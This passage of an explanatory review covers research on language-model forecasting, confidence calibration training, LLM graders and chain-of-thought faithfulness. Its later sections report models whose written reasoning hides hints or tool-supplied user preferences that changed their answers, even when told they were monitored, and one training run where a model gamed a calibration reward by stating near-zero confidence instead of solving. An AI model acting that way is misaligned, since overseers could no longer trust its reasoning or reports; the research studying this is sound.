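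The two prompts differed in more than whether they asked for reasons. The direct prompt told the model that it was an expert superforecaster and should fall back on the base rate if it could not answer. The for-and-against prompt asked the model to reconsider its probability, which could account for some of the gain.

The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 on the 200 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.054 behind when it forecast directly and 0.040 behind when it wrote reasons, so writing reasons closed about a quarter of the gap.

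Karger and colleagues also gave models the crowd's current forecast on questions from markets and forecasting sites. On the 76 such questions in the smaller set, GPT-4 Turbo's score worsened from 0.095 with a direct forecast to 0.123 with reasons, and GPT-4's worsened from 0.096 to 0.126. Repeating the crowd's forecast would have scored 0.073. Writing reasons seems to have led these two models away from a good forecast, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 0.117 to 0.107. The scoring exaggerates the harm, because ForecastBench compares forecasts on unresolved market questions with the crowd's later forecast, which favours any model that stays close to the crowd.

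ForecastBench now has one leaderboard for models without added tools and another for complete forecasting systems, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains. Neither is designed to compare a direct forecast with a reasoned one from the same model, so the July 2024 scores remain the most useful for that comparison.

### Testing 37 instructions

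*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested which instructions improve forecasts. The researchers put each of 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench to four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) with 38 prompts. All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. One was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of the year, and another was whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on one day than a week earlier. The models had no access to news, so any reasons they gave had to come from their training.

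The control prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100% in a fixed format. The other 37 prompts added to this or reworded it, usually in a sentence or two. The control prompt did not stop a model from reasoning before it gave the number, and every prompt had the same 2,000-token limit. The experiment therefore measured the effect of asking for reasons, which may be smaller than the effect of reasoning itself.

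The table lists some of the results. Negative changes are improvements on the control, and the last column shows how far forecasts were from 50% on average.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simple average | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | 13.4 points |
| Reason step by step (chain of thought) | −0.011 | −0.016 | 17.2 points |
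| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | −0.016 | 15.9 points |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Explain how it happened, then how it didn't (premortem) | −0.008 | −0.013 | 15.4 points |
| Repeat the question first | −0.006 | −0.011 | 13.8 points |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 | 13.7 points |
| Update a prior with each piece of evidence (Bayesian reasoning) | +0.030 | +0.025 | 19.9 points |
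| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 | +0.028 | 17.5 points |

The main analysis accounted for the tendency of some questions and some models to produce larger differences than others. After a correction for the number of prompts tested, only the last two instructions had a significant effect, and both made forecasts worse.

Schoenegger and colleagues also ran a simpler test on each prompt, checking whether its average difference from the control over roughly 390 forecasts differed from zero. After the same correction, three prompts did significantly better than the control. In these, the researchers told the model to start from the base rate, to estimate in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, or to state a general principle first. Chain of thought, pros and cons, and the premortem narrowly missed significance.

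The simpler tests overstate the evidence because they treat all 390 differences as independent, although four models answered the same 100 questions. If a surprising outcome on one question favours a prompt, it may do so for all four models and count as four successes. Both analyses also compare every prompt with the same set of control forecasts, so if those happened to be unusually poor, all the other prompts would look good. In the simple averages, 25 of the 37 prompts beat the control. Repeating the question produced most of the improvement that listing pros and cons did, so the small gains may have little to do with weighing reasons.

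The main analysis is, however, slightly less negative than Schoenegger and colleagues suggest. They write that nothing else was significant even before the correction, but the p-values they label as uncorrected appear to be corrected already. For chain of thought, they list a p-value of 0.25, but the z-ratio they report, −2.04, corresponds to 0.04. Before correction, chain of thought and the three prompts that passed the simpler tests would all have been significant improvements. These four results are suggestive, but about two of 37 useless prompts would reach significance by chance.

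The study could also have missed a real benefit. Given the margin of error in the main analysis, asking for pros and cons could have improved scores by as much as 0.020 or worsened them by as much as 0.002. The models scored between 0.208 and 0.227 on average, so an improvement of 0.020 would be worthwhile. If differences between prompts vary as much as they did here, a test would need nearly 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.01.

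### Bolder forecasts

Most of the prompts that asked for reasoning pushed forecasts away from 50%. Whether this helps depends on how often the forecasts move in the right direction. Let $a$ be a forecast minus 0.5, and let $s$ be 1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not. The Brier score of the forecast is then

$$\left(a-\frac{s}{2}\right)^2=0.25+a^2-as.$$

The term $a^2$ is the penalty for a bold forecast, and it applies whatever the outcome. The term $as$ is positive when the forecast leans the right way and negative when it leans the wrong way. Schoenegger and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts for each prompt, from which we can calculate the average $a^2$. We can then use the change in the average score to work out the change in the average $as$. The figures below are relative to the control, and are approximate because models sometimes declined to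 give a forecast.

| Instruction | Extra cost of boldness | Extra gain from leaning the right way | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.017 | 0.033 | −0.016 |
| Base rate first | 0.012 | 0.028 | −0.016 |
| Pros and cons | 0.003 | 0.017 | −0.014 |
| Premortem | 0.003 | 0.016 | −0.013 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 0.027 | 0.002 | +0.025 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |

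Chain of thought made forecasts more extreme, but they leaned toward the correct outcome often enough that the gain was twice the penalty for being more extreme. Bayesian reasoning made forecasts more extreme still, with almost no offsetting gain, as in the earlier variance calculation when reasons are pure noise. The prompt to choose among five answers made forecasts about as extreme as chain of thought did, but they leaned toward the wrong outcome more. The extremity of the forecasts alone therefore doesn't explain which prompts did harm.

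Asking for pros and cons had a different effect from chain of thought. It left the forecasts almost as cautious as the control forecasts and seems to have made them slightly better informed, but the whole improvement is small enough to be due to chance.

Chain of thought lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 43.5%. If most of the events did not happen, lowering every forecast could explain some of the 0.033 gain from leaning toward the correct outcome. But if 40% of the events happened, this shift would account for only about 0.004 of that gain, so it is unlikely to be the main explanation.

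Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian prompt led models to imitate the form of Bayesian updating without the probabilistic reasoning behind it. This could happen if a model counts the same evidence more than once. The prompt told models to produce a new probability after each piece of information. Suppose a model starts at 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3, and doubles the odds for each of three signs that a minister will resign. It ends at 16 to 3, or 84%. If all three signs stem from the same newspaper story, the odds should double only once, to 4 to 3, or 57%.

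Proposing five answers may have made forecasts worse because the prompt told the model to select the most promising one, whereas people who make several estimates benefit mainly from averaging them. In forecasting, the candidate answers are different probabilities, and the one with the most persuasive argument may be the most extreme. A similar prompt, which asked for three answers reached by different lines of reasoning and then the most consistent one, also did slightly worse than the control, by a non-significant 0.009.

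The warning about overconfidence did not affect accuracy or bring forecasts closer to 50%. Similar warnings had also done little for people.

### Longer prompts and reasoning models

Schoenegger and colleagues then tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions. They added two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini.

One prompt combined five techniques from research on human judgement. The model had to start from a base rate, list pros and cons, explain how the event had come about and how it had failed to, imagine further scenarios, and say how many of 100 similar cases would end in a yes. This improved the Brier score by 0.009, which was not significant. When the prompt also included techniques from research on language models, the improvement was 0.006. The five human-judgement techniques together did no better than asking only for pros and cons had in the first study.

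Halawi's for-and-against prompt, with small changes to the format, was among the 18 prompts. It made forecasts worse by 0.003 in the main analysis and better by 0.004 in the simple average, so it had no clear effect. Karger and colleagues had found larger gains from much the same prompt, but they had stopped models from reasoning in the direct condition. In the later study, the two reasoning models reasoned under the control prompt, and some of the other models may have too. If so, most of the benefit comes from reasoning at all, and listing reasons on each side adds little.

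Only one of the 18 prompts had a significant effect, and it made forecasts worse by 0.023. Superforecasters had written that prompt for ForecastBench. The model first gives the odds of the event. It then thinks of two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely if true, gives new odds assuming each one is true, and finally settles on overall odds.

This procedure leaves out half of the calculation. To use a related event $B$ in judging the probability of $A$, a forecaster needs

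$$P(A)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)+P(A\mid\text{not }B)\,P(\text{not }B).$$

The prompt asks only for the odds of $A$ if $B$ is true. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of falling ($A$), rising to 60% if its coalition splits ($B$). Considering a split doesn't make one more likely, so the forecast should stay at 30%. A model that averages the two numbers will forecast 45%. If most of the conditions it generates favour the event, its forecasts will be too high. This may have happened, because the average forecast with this prompt was 50%, while each model's average across all the prompts was between 41.5% and 44.8%, at least for the models with reported extremes.

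The harm from the odds prompt is less certain than the main analysis suggests. In the simpler test, the prompt made forecasts worse by 0.016, which was not significant after correction. Karger and colleagues had also used it with news articles. On their full question set, it did about as well as the for-and-against prompt with news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.159 with the odds prompt and 0.154 with the for-and-against prompt, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.162 and 0.163.

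The prompts had similar effects on o1 and o1-mini as on the other models. Hidden reasoning did not make o1 a noticeably better forecaster. It scored 0.216 on average, compared with 0.208 for GPT-4o, whose training data ended in the same month. The study was not designed to compare models, but this is some evidence that the early reasoning models' advantage on maths problems did not extend to forecasting without news.

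### AI forecasting in late 2026

All the models in these prompt tests date from 2024 or earlier, and forecasting systems have improved a lot since. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals scored 0.26 points more per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

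| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so averaging their forecasts did not make up for including so many weaker ones.

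In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. The Metaculus result avoids this weakness because people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly short-term or generated from datasets.

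The leading systems are usually specialized, and some include models trained to forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems.

Better models probably account for much of the progress since 2024. According to *FutureEval*, Metaculus runs major models with one fixed prompt, so when newer models score higher on its leaderboard, a change in prompt cannot explain the improvement.

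The old prompt results may not apply to current models. A model that already reasons at length benefits less from an instruction to think step by step. It might also follow the Bayesian prompt properly, which would remove the harm. No test on the models of late 2026 seems to compare as many ways of weighing reasons as Schoenegger and colleagues did.

Surveys of bot developers are more recent but weaker evidence. After the autumn 2025 tournament, 39 developers told Metaculus how they had built their bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concludes that once everyone uses a leading model, scaffolding makes a much larger difference. Scaffolding is the software around the model, which can search for news, supply prompts and combine several forecasts. But developers who build elaborate scaffolding probably also spend more time testing their bots and correcting mistakes, just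 as human forecasters who write about both sides may be more diligent.

The effect of reasons is hard to isolate in current forecasters such as Cassi AI's system. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. The leaderboard scores only that probability, so the system's success could come more from the search or the use of several models than from weighing reasons.

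## Asking language models for the number before or after they reason

A prompt that asks for reasons before a forecast differs from a plain request both in asking for reasons and in putting them first. As in the studies of people, a clean test of order would ask for reasons in every prompt and vary only whether the number comes before or after them.

Because a language model writes its reply in order, reasons that follow a number can't affect it. So if a model does no hidden reasoning, it should give nearly the same number whether it adds reasons afterward or gives none at all. The numbers could differ only because the request for reasons itself might change the model's answer. For such models, comparing numbers given without reasons to numbers given after reasons, as the first round of ForecastBench did, is therefore a fair substitute for testing the effect of order.

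Comparing the two orders doesn't work for reasoning models, because their hidden reasoning comes before the whole visible reply. The model reasons before it gives a number in both cases, so the test only measures whether a visible explanation adds anything to the hidden reasoning. This can easily happen by accident if the model is left on its default settings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) describes a model's reasoning effort setting as controlling how much it reasons internally before a verdict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the researchers left that setting at the vendors' defaults, which were medium effort for the GPT and Gemini models. Swapping the verdict and the explanation in those replies would still have left hidden reasoning before the verdict. A number-first test needs a model with its reasoning switched off, or one that states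 a number before its reasoning starts.

### Asking the same model twice

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models how likely they were to answer each question correctly, had them answer it, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right. The questions covered factual recall, logic and maths. Kale selected them so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total.

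| Model and subject | ECE, before → after answering | AUROC, before → after answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, factual | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 → 0.27 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.50 → 0.79 |

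Of the 21 combinations of model and subject, including those with the five open models, answering before giving the number improved ECE in 19 and AUROC in 20. Most of the gains were small, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck. The open models could write at most 32 tokens when they gave a number, so they had no room to work on the problem beforehand. However, the two prompts differed in wording. Only the prompt used before answering told the model to think about how many steps the problem needed and how it might fail.

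Kale also trained simple statistical models to predict from the open models' internal activations whether their answers would be right. On factual questions, predictions from activations before the answer had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the confidence the models stated after answering. The early predictions also did better on logic and maths. The comparison favours the statistical models because they learned from examples of right and wrong answers, but it suggests that asking too early is not the main reason stated confidence is poor.

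### Training a model to state one number

Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the attempts that earned higher rewards more likely. The usual reward counts only right answers, so it rewards lucky guesses and doesn't penalize a model for sounding sure when it is wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for miscalibration. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then states a number. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the number. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected reward is

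$$p-\left[p(1-p)+(q-p)^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right and its stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. If the reward were only the penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. ECE was 0.03 after RLCR, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the share of right answers was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, average ECE was 0.21 after RLCR and 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

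Most of this improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09 on the original type of question and 0.26 on the others. These increases may overstate the value of the analysis, because the model had always written one during training. Adding an analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only to 0.34 and 0.39. In both versions, the number still came after the reasoning and the answer.

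Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, train a model to state its confidence before it answers. Their method, CoCA, rewards the model when its stated confidence is close to the share of its attempts at the problem that succeed. This calibration reward applies only to the tokens that state the confidence, and the reward for right answers applies only to the rest of the reply. When Li and colleagues instead trained a model for accuracy first and calibration afterwards, it learned to game the calibration reward. For a simple vector problem, it gave a confidence of 0.003 and a request for more context instead of a solution.

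They also compared CoCA with their own run of RLCR on the same 7-billion-parameter model, after training both on maths.

| Questions | AUROC, number after answer (RLCR) | AUROC, number before answer (CoCA) | Tokens written by the time the number is complete (RLCR / CoCA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.85 | 0.73 | 840 / 10 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.74 | 209 / 10 |
| Factual | 0.67 | 0.70 | 122 / 10 |

RLCR's lead on maths comes mostly from two exams with 30 questions each. CoCA got only one question right on one of these exams, so its AUROC there depends on its confidence on that question. The methods tied at 0.66 on one of the two larger sets of maths problems, and RLCR led by 0.91 to 0.86 on the other. Li and colleagues did not report ECE for this comparison, but a number that a model is trained to give before reasoning seems to rank questions about as well as one given after, and it takes far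 less computation. A system could use the early number to send a hard problem to a stronger model before generating an answer.

### Training for both numbers

Finlay and colleagues argue that a model's chance of solving a problem and the chance that its finished answer is right need different training targets. In their method, CALIBER, the model states both numbers in every reply, the first before it reasons and the second after it answers. CALIBER compares the first number with the share of right answers in 32 attempts at the problem, and the second with 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

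The argument is stronger for the number given after reasoning. If that number has to match the model's share of successes on a problem, it should ideally be the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't serve its purpose of telling them apart. Scoring the number given before reasoning against single outcomes only makes the training signal noisier, because the best value is still the model's success rate on the problem.

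Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems with numerical answers. They also trained simplified versions of earlier methods in the same way. The table shows results on new problems of the same kind. For methods with two numbers, it shows the scores for the late one.

| Position of the number and its target | 7B: ECE | 7B: Brier | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: Brier | 30B: AUROC |
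|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After, no calibration training | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.528 |
| After, this answer (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
| After, share of successes | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.787 |
| After, a mixture of both targets | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.115 | 0.811 |
| Before, share of successes (simplified CoCA) | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
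| Both, matched targets (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |
| Both, swapped targets | 0.024 | 0.126 | 0.790 | 0.087 | 0.127 | 0.739 |

For the 7B model, CALIBER's ECE was 0.028, 52.5% lower than the 0.059 of the best method that states one number. Matching the targets can't explain this difference, because the version with swapped targets had a slightly lower ECE, 0.024. Stating two numbers or training in two stages may have helped instead. For the 30B model, CALIBER's ECE was almost the same as that of the best single-number method, but the version with swapped targets did much worse.

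The third and fifth rows allow a direct comparison of positions because both methods used the same target. On these maths problems, the early number had a slightly lower ECE but was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The 30B model's early number had an AUROC of 0.508 and a Brier score no better than if the model had always stated its overall share of right answers.

The early number is weak partly because of how the model is trained. All attempts at a problem share the same target, so if the model keeps stating similar numbers, they earn similar rewards and it learns little. Wang and colleagues describe a related limit: reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model already produces. They therefore first train the model on examples with a wider range of values. CoCA's separate rewards also help with this problem, but Finlay and colleagues left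 them out to keep the methods comparable. CALIBER instead begins with a stage that trains only the early number.

The researchers also tested the models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and on two sets of factual questions. The figures are ECE.

| Questions | 7B: best single number | 7B: CALIBER | 7B: swapped targets | 30B: best single number | 30B: CALIBER | 30B: swapped targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
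| GPQA | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.374 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

These results support matched targets much better than the maths results do. CALIBER beat the swapped version in all six comparisons and the best single-number method in five. But it did not improve discrimination, since on every set some method with a single late number had an AUROC at least as high. When the early and late numbers both had the share of successes as their target, the late one had a better Brier score and AUROC in all six cases.

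### How the number changes during reasoning

CALIBER provides another before-and-after comparison, because each reply contains a probability from before the reasoning and one from after it. Finlay and colleagues report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting these averages by the shares of right and wrong answers gives the overall means below.

| Model and questions | Share right | Mean before | Mean after | Gap between right and wrong answers, before → after |
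|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 78.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 15.9 → 29.0 points |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 51.7% | 43.0% | 1.8 → 5.8 points |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 59.4% | 71.2% | 12.7 → 27.3 points |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 37.5% | 34.5% | 5.7 → 12.9 points |
| 30B, maths | 81.7% | 93.2% | 82.7% | 2.4 → 22.2 points |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.2 → 14.4 points |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 89.3% | 68.0% | 1.4 → 27.2 points |
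| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 87.6% | 44.7% | 0.2 → 9.1 points |

The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers widened in every case, so the number given after reasoning did reflect the quality of the answer. In one example, the 7B model had to work out how many people each flu patient infects if 196 people are ill after two rounds. It set up the wrong equation, found that no whole number fitted and guessed 14. It didn't find its mistake, but its confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.30.

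The 30B model's early number, by contrast, averaged about 90% on every set of questions, including one where the model was right 5% of the time. CALIBER's good results for this model therefore don't show that it learned to predict which problems it would solve. The early number may have been poor because it was trained on its own for only 100 steps, compared with 400 for the 7B model.

Reasoning also didn't always bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy. On TriviaQA, the 7B model went from 3.6 points underconfident to 8.2 points overconfident, even though its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

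### Explaining a grade before or after giving it

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. Studies of grading have compared putting the reasons before and after the answer more directly than studies of confidence have, although most graders give a verdict or a rating, not a probability.

An early study, *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), had models rate conversations and found that writing the analysis before the rating gave better results on 85% of the measures. When the rating came first, it sometimes contradicted the reasons that followed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared explaining first with giving no explanation, and found that graders' judgements were generally less consistent without one.

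In contrast, the study that comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two orders favored putting the verdict first. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had graders decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria. The grader wrote a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or only a verdict. The researchers trained small models on the verdicts and then tested those models. Putting the verdict first produced the best or joint-best model in 12 of 16 comparisons.

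Nearly all of that advantage came from the weaker of the two graders, Qwen2.5-3B. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained with its verdict-first grades scored 0.018 higher on average than those trained with its critique-first grades, and 0.010 higher than those trained with its verdicts alone. A critique can't change a verdict that comes before it, so the 0.010 must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance, and much of the 0.018 could too. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-20B, the average difference between the two orders was less than 0.001. That grader is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned before giving either part of its reply.

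Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader's faulty critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. This is plausible, but the greater leniency of verdict-first graders could also explain the accuracy results. They recognized more of the criteria that an answer met but also passed more that it failed. If answers meet 80% of the criteria, a grader that becomes 5 points more accurate on those and 5 points less accurate on the rest gains 3 points overall without judging any better. The verdicts counted as correct were the majority opinion of three larger language models, so the graders may have been copying those models' habits.

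Critiques agreed with verdicts more often when the verdict came first, in seven of eight settings. This is the opposite of the 2024 result, but it isn't evidence of better judgement, because we would expect the same pattern if the grader fits its critique to the verdict. To prevent such fitting, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes having the grader first write notes that cite passages from the source. The notes can't change afterwards, and the grader has to base its scores on them alone.

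### When both numbers are about the same event

CALIBER's two targets differ because a model may solve a maths problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The outcome of a yes-or-no forecast, such as whether a government falls by June, doesn't depend on what the model writes, so the probabilities it gives before and after reasoning have the same target. Unlike in maths, the model has no finished answer to check after it reasons, so the later probability should score better only if the reasoning brings in useful information.

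The distinction returns if the prompt asks how likely the model is to be right. Suppose that an event has a probability of 0.8, and that a model predicts "yes" on 70% of its attempts and "no" on the others, regardless of what will happen. Before it chooses, its chance of being right is

$$0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=0.62.$$

After the model chooses "yes", the chance is 0.8, and after it chooses "no", the chance is 0.2. The early answer of 0.62 would be perfectly calibrated as a statement about the model but a poor forecast of the event. Asking for the probability of the event avoids this problem.

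Training a model to forecast is also harder than training it to solve maths problems. A developer can see how often the model succeeds at a maths problem by running it 32 times, but 32 forecasts of one event share a single outcome. The developer therefore needs many more events to learn whether 0.6 was a good forecast.

No published forecasting experiment seems to swap the order of the rationale and the probability while keeping everything else fixed. The odds-first prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues tested also changed the method of reasoning, and the studies of people have similar gaps. The nearest test is *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), in which models predicted football matches and gave either the scoreline or the probabilities first. The average Brier scores differed by only 0.0008, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0044 to 0.0029, which rules out all but a small effect. When the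 probabilities came first, the share of predicted scorelines that were draws rose by about 4 percentage points, although the average probability the models gave to a draw fell slightly. But a scoreline is a second prediction rather than a reason, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether writing reasons first would improve a forecast.

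## Whether a model's written reasons determine its number

Asking a model for reasons before a probability can improve the probability only if the reasons influence it. The model might arrive at a number while processing the question and then write reasons that fit. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a model may need its reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out information from the prompt that affected the answer. Whether the reasoning changes the number matters most for calibration, but omissions also matter to anyone who checks a forecast by reading the rationale.

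### Planted hints

In the best-known test of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to the prompt and check whether the rationale mentions it. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and argues for it without mentioning the professor, the rationale has left out something that probably changed the answer.

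*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints could change models' answers even when the models' reasoning did not mention them. Chen and colleagues reported the same problem in reasoning models in 2025. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the test on three small models with three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the rationales did not mention it. For two larger models, one of them a reasoning model, the rate was still high but fell as low as 65% on one set of questions.

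The language model that checked whether the rationales mentioned the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the rationales it flagged did mention the hint, and it flagged only 31% of all those that did. These errors nearly cancel out in the overall rate, so if it flagged 20% of rationales, the true figure would be about 23%. But they make it hard to tell which rationales left the hint out.

Newer models have the same problem, and its extent depends on where the information comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt reveals which side the user favours, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a retrieved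 email.

The researchers took the answers that matched the user's preference and counted how often the reasoning mentioned an intention to tailor the answer to that preference. All 15 models mentioned this less often when the preference came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Forecasting systems also get much of their evidence through tools, so their rationales may similarly omit what influenced the forecast.

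In some cases, though, the written reasons may have omitted the preference because it didn't affect the answer. Answers matched the preference only 43 to 58% of the time, and each scenario appeared with a preference for each side, so an answer that ignored the preference could still match it by chance.

### Incomplete reasons that still matter

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rationale can affect a model's answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. To test this, they took rationales that models had written after seeing a hint but without mentioning it, and gave them to the models with the original question and no hint. With the professor hint, these rationales raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so part of the hint's influence came through the text itself.

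A forecast could go wrong in the same way if a model reads a pundit's prediction and then lists genuine reasons for the same outcome without mentioning the pundit. Those reasons might then raise the probability it gives. The rationale would not accurately show where the forecast came from, but changing the rationale would still change the forecast.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mention hints more often if they get more attempts. Given 16 attempts per question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once on nearly 90% of questions. They take this as evidence that the other rationales were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its rationales would do equally well, because

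$$1-0.87^{16}\approx0.89.$$

Someone who reads a single reply would still usually miss the influence. Extra attempts made little difference to the small models for hints that the researchers placed in metadata or marked with black squares.

### Removing or replacing the reasoning

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it. Answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and most on two that involve logical reasoning. This dependence was not strongly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy.

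Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of two-option question. They first replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. They then replaced the reasoning with flawed reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer. On questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, this changed more than half of each model's answers.

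So a model may not need its own reasons to reach an answer, but bad reasons can still make it change that answer. The researchers used only questions that the models had first answered correctly, so every change was a mistake. Telling a model to argue for the other side could therefore change its number even where its usual reasoning has little effect, but the change may not be an improvement.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

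Cox and colleagues also trained probes, simple statistical models that predict a model's final answer from its internal activations, and applied them to the last token before the reasoning began. The AUROC below measures how well the probes separated questions the model would answer "yes" from those it would answer "no". All the figures are averages over the five models.

| Task | AUROC of the probe before reasoning | Share right, without → with reasoning |
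|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4% → 79.6% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 85.8% → 85.6% |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.910 | 72.2% → 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 68.6% → 78.2% |

The probes were nearly perfect on the two tasks where reasoning hardly changed accuracy. They were weakest on logical deduction, where the models presumably had to work out more of the answer as they wrote.

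If a question clearly points to "yes", a probe can predict that answer even when the model's reasoning could still change it, for example by turning up a good objection. Cox and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding a vector to the activations that pushed the model towards the other answer. The answer often changed, and one model's reasoning supported the new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the researchers added the vector at every token of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that a decision made before the reasoning determined the answer.

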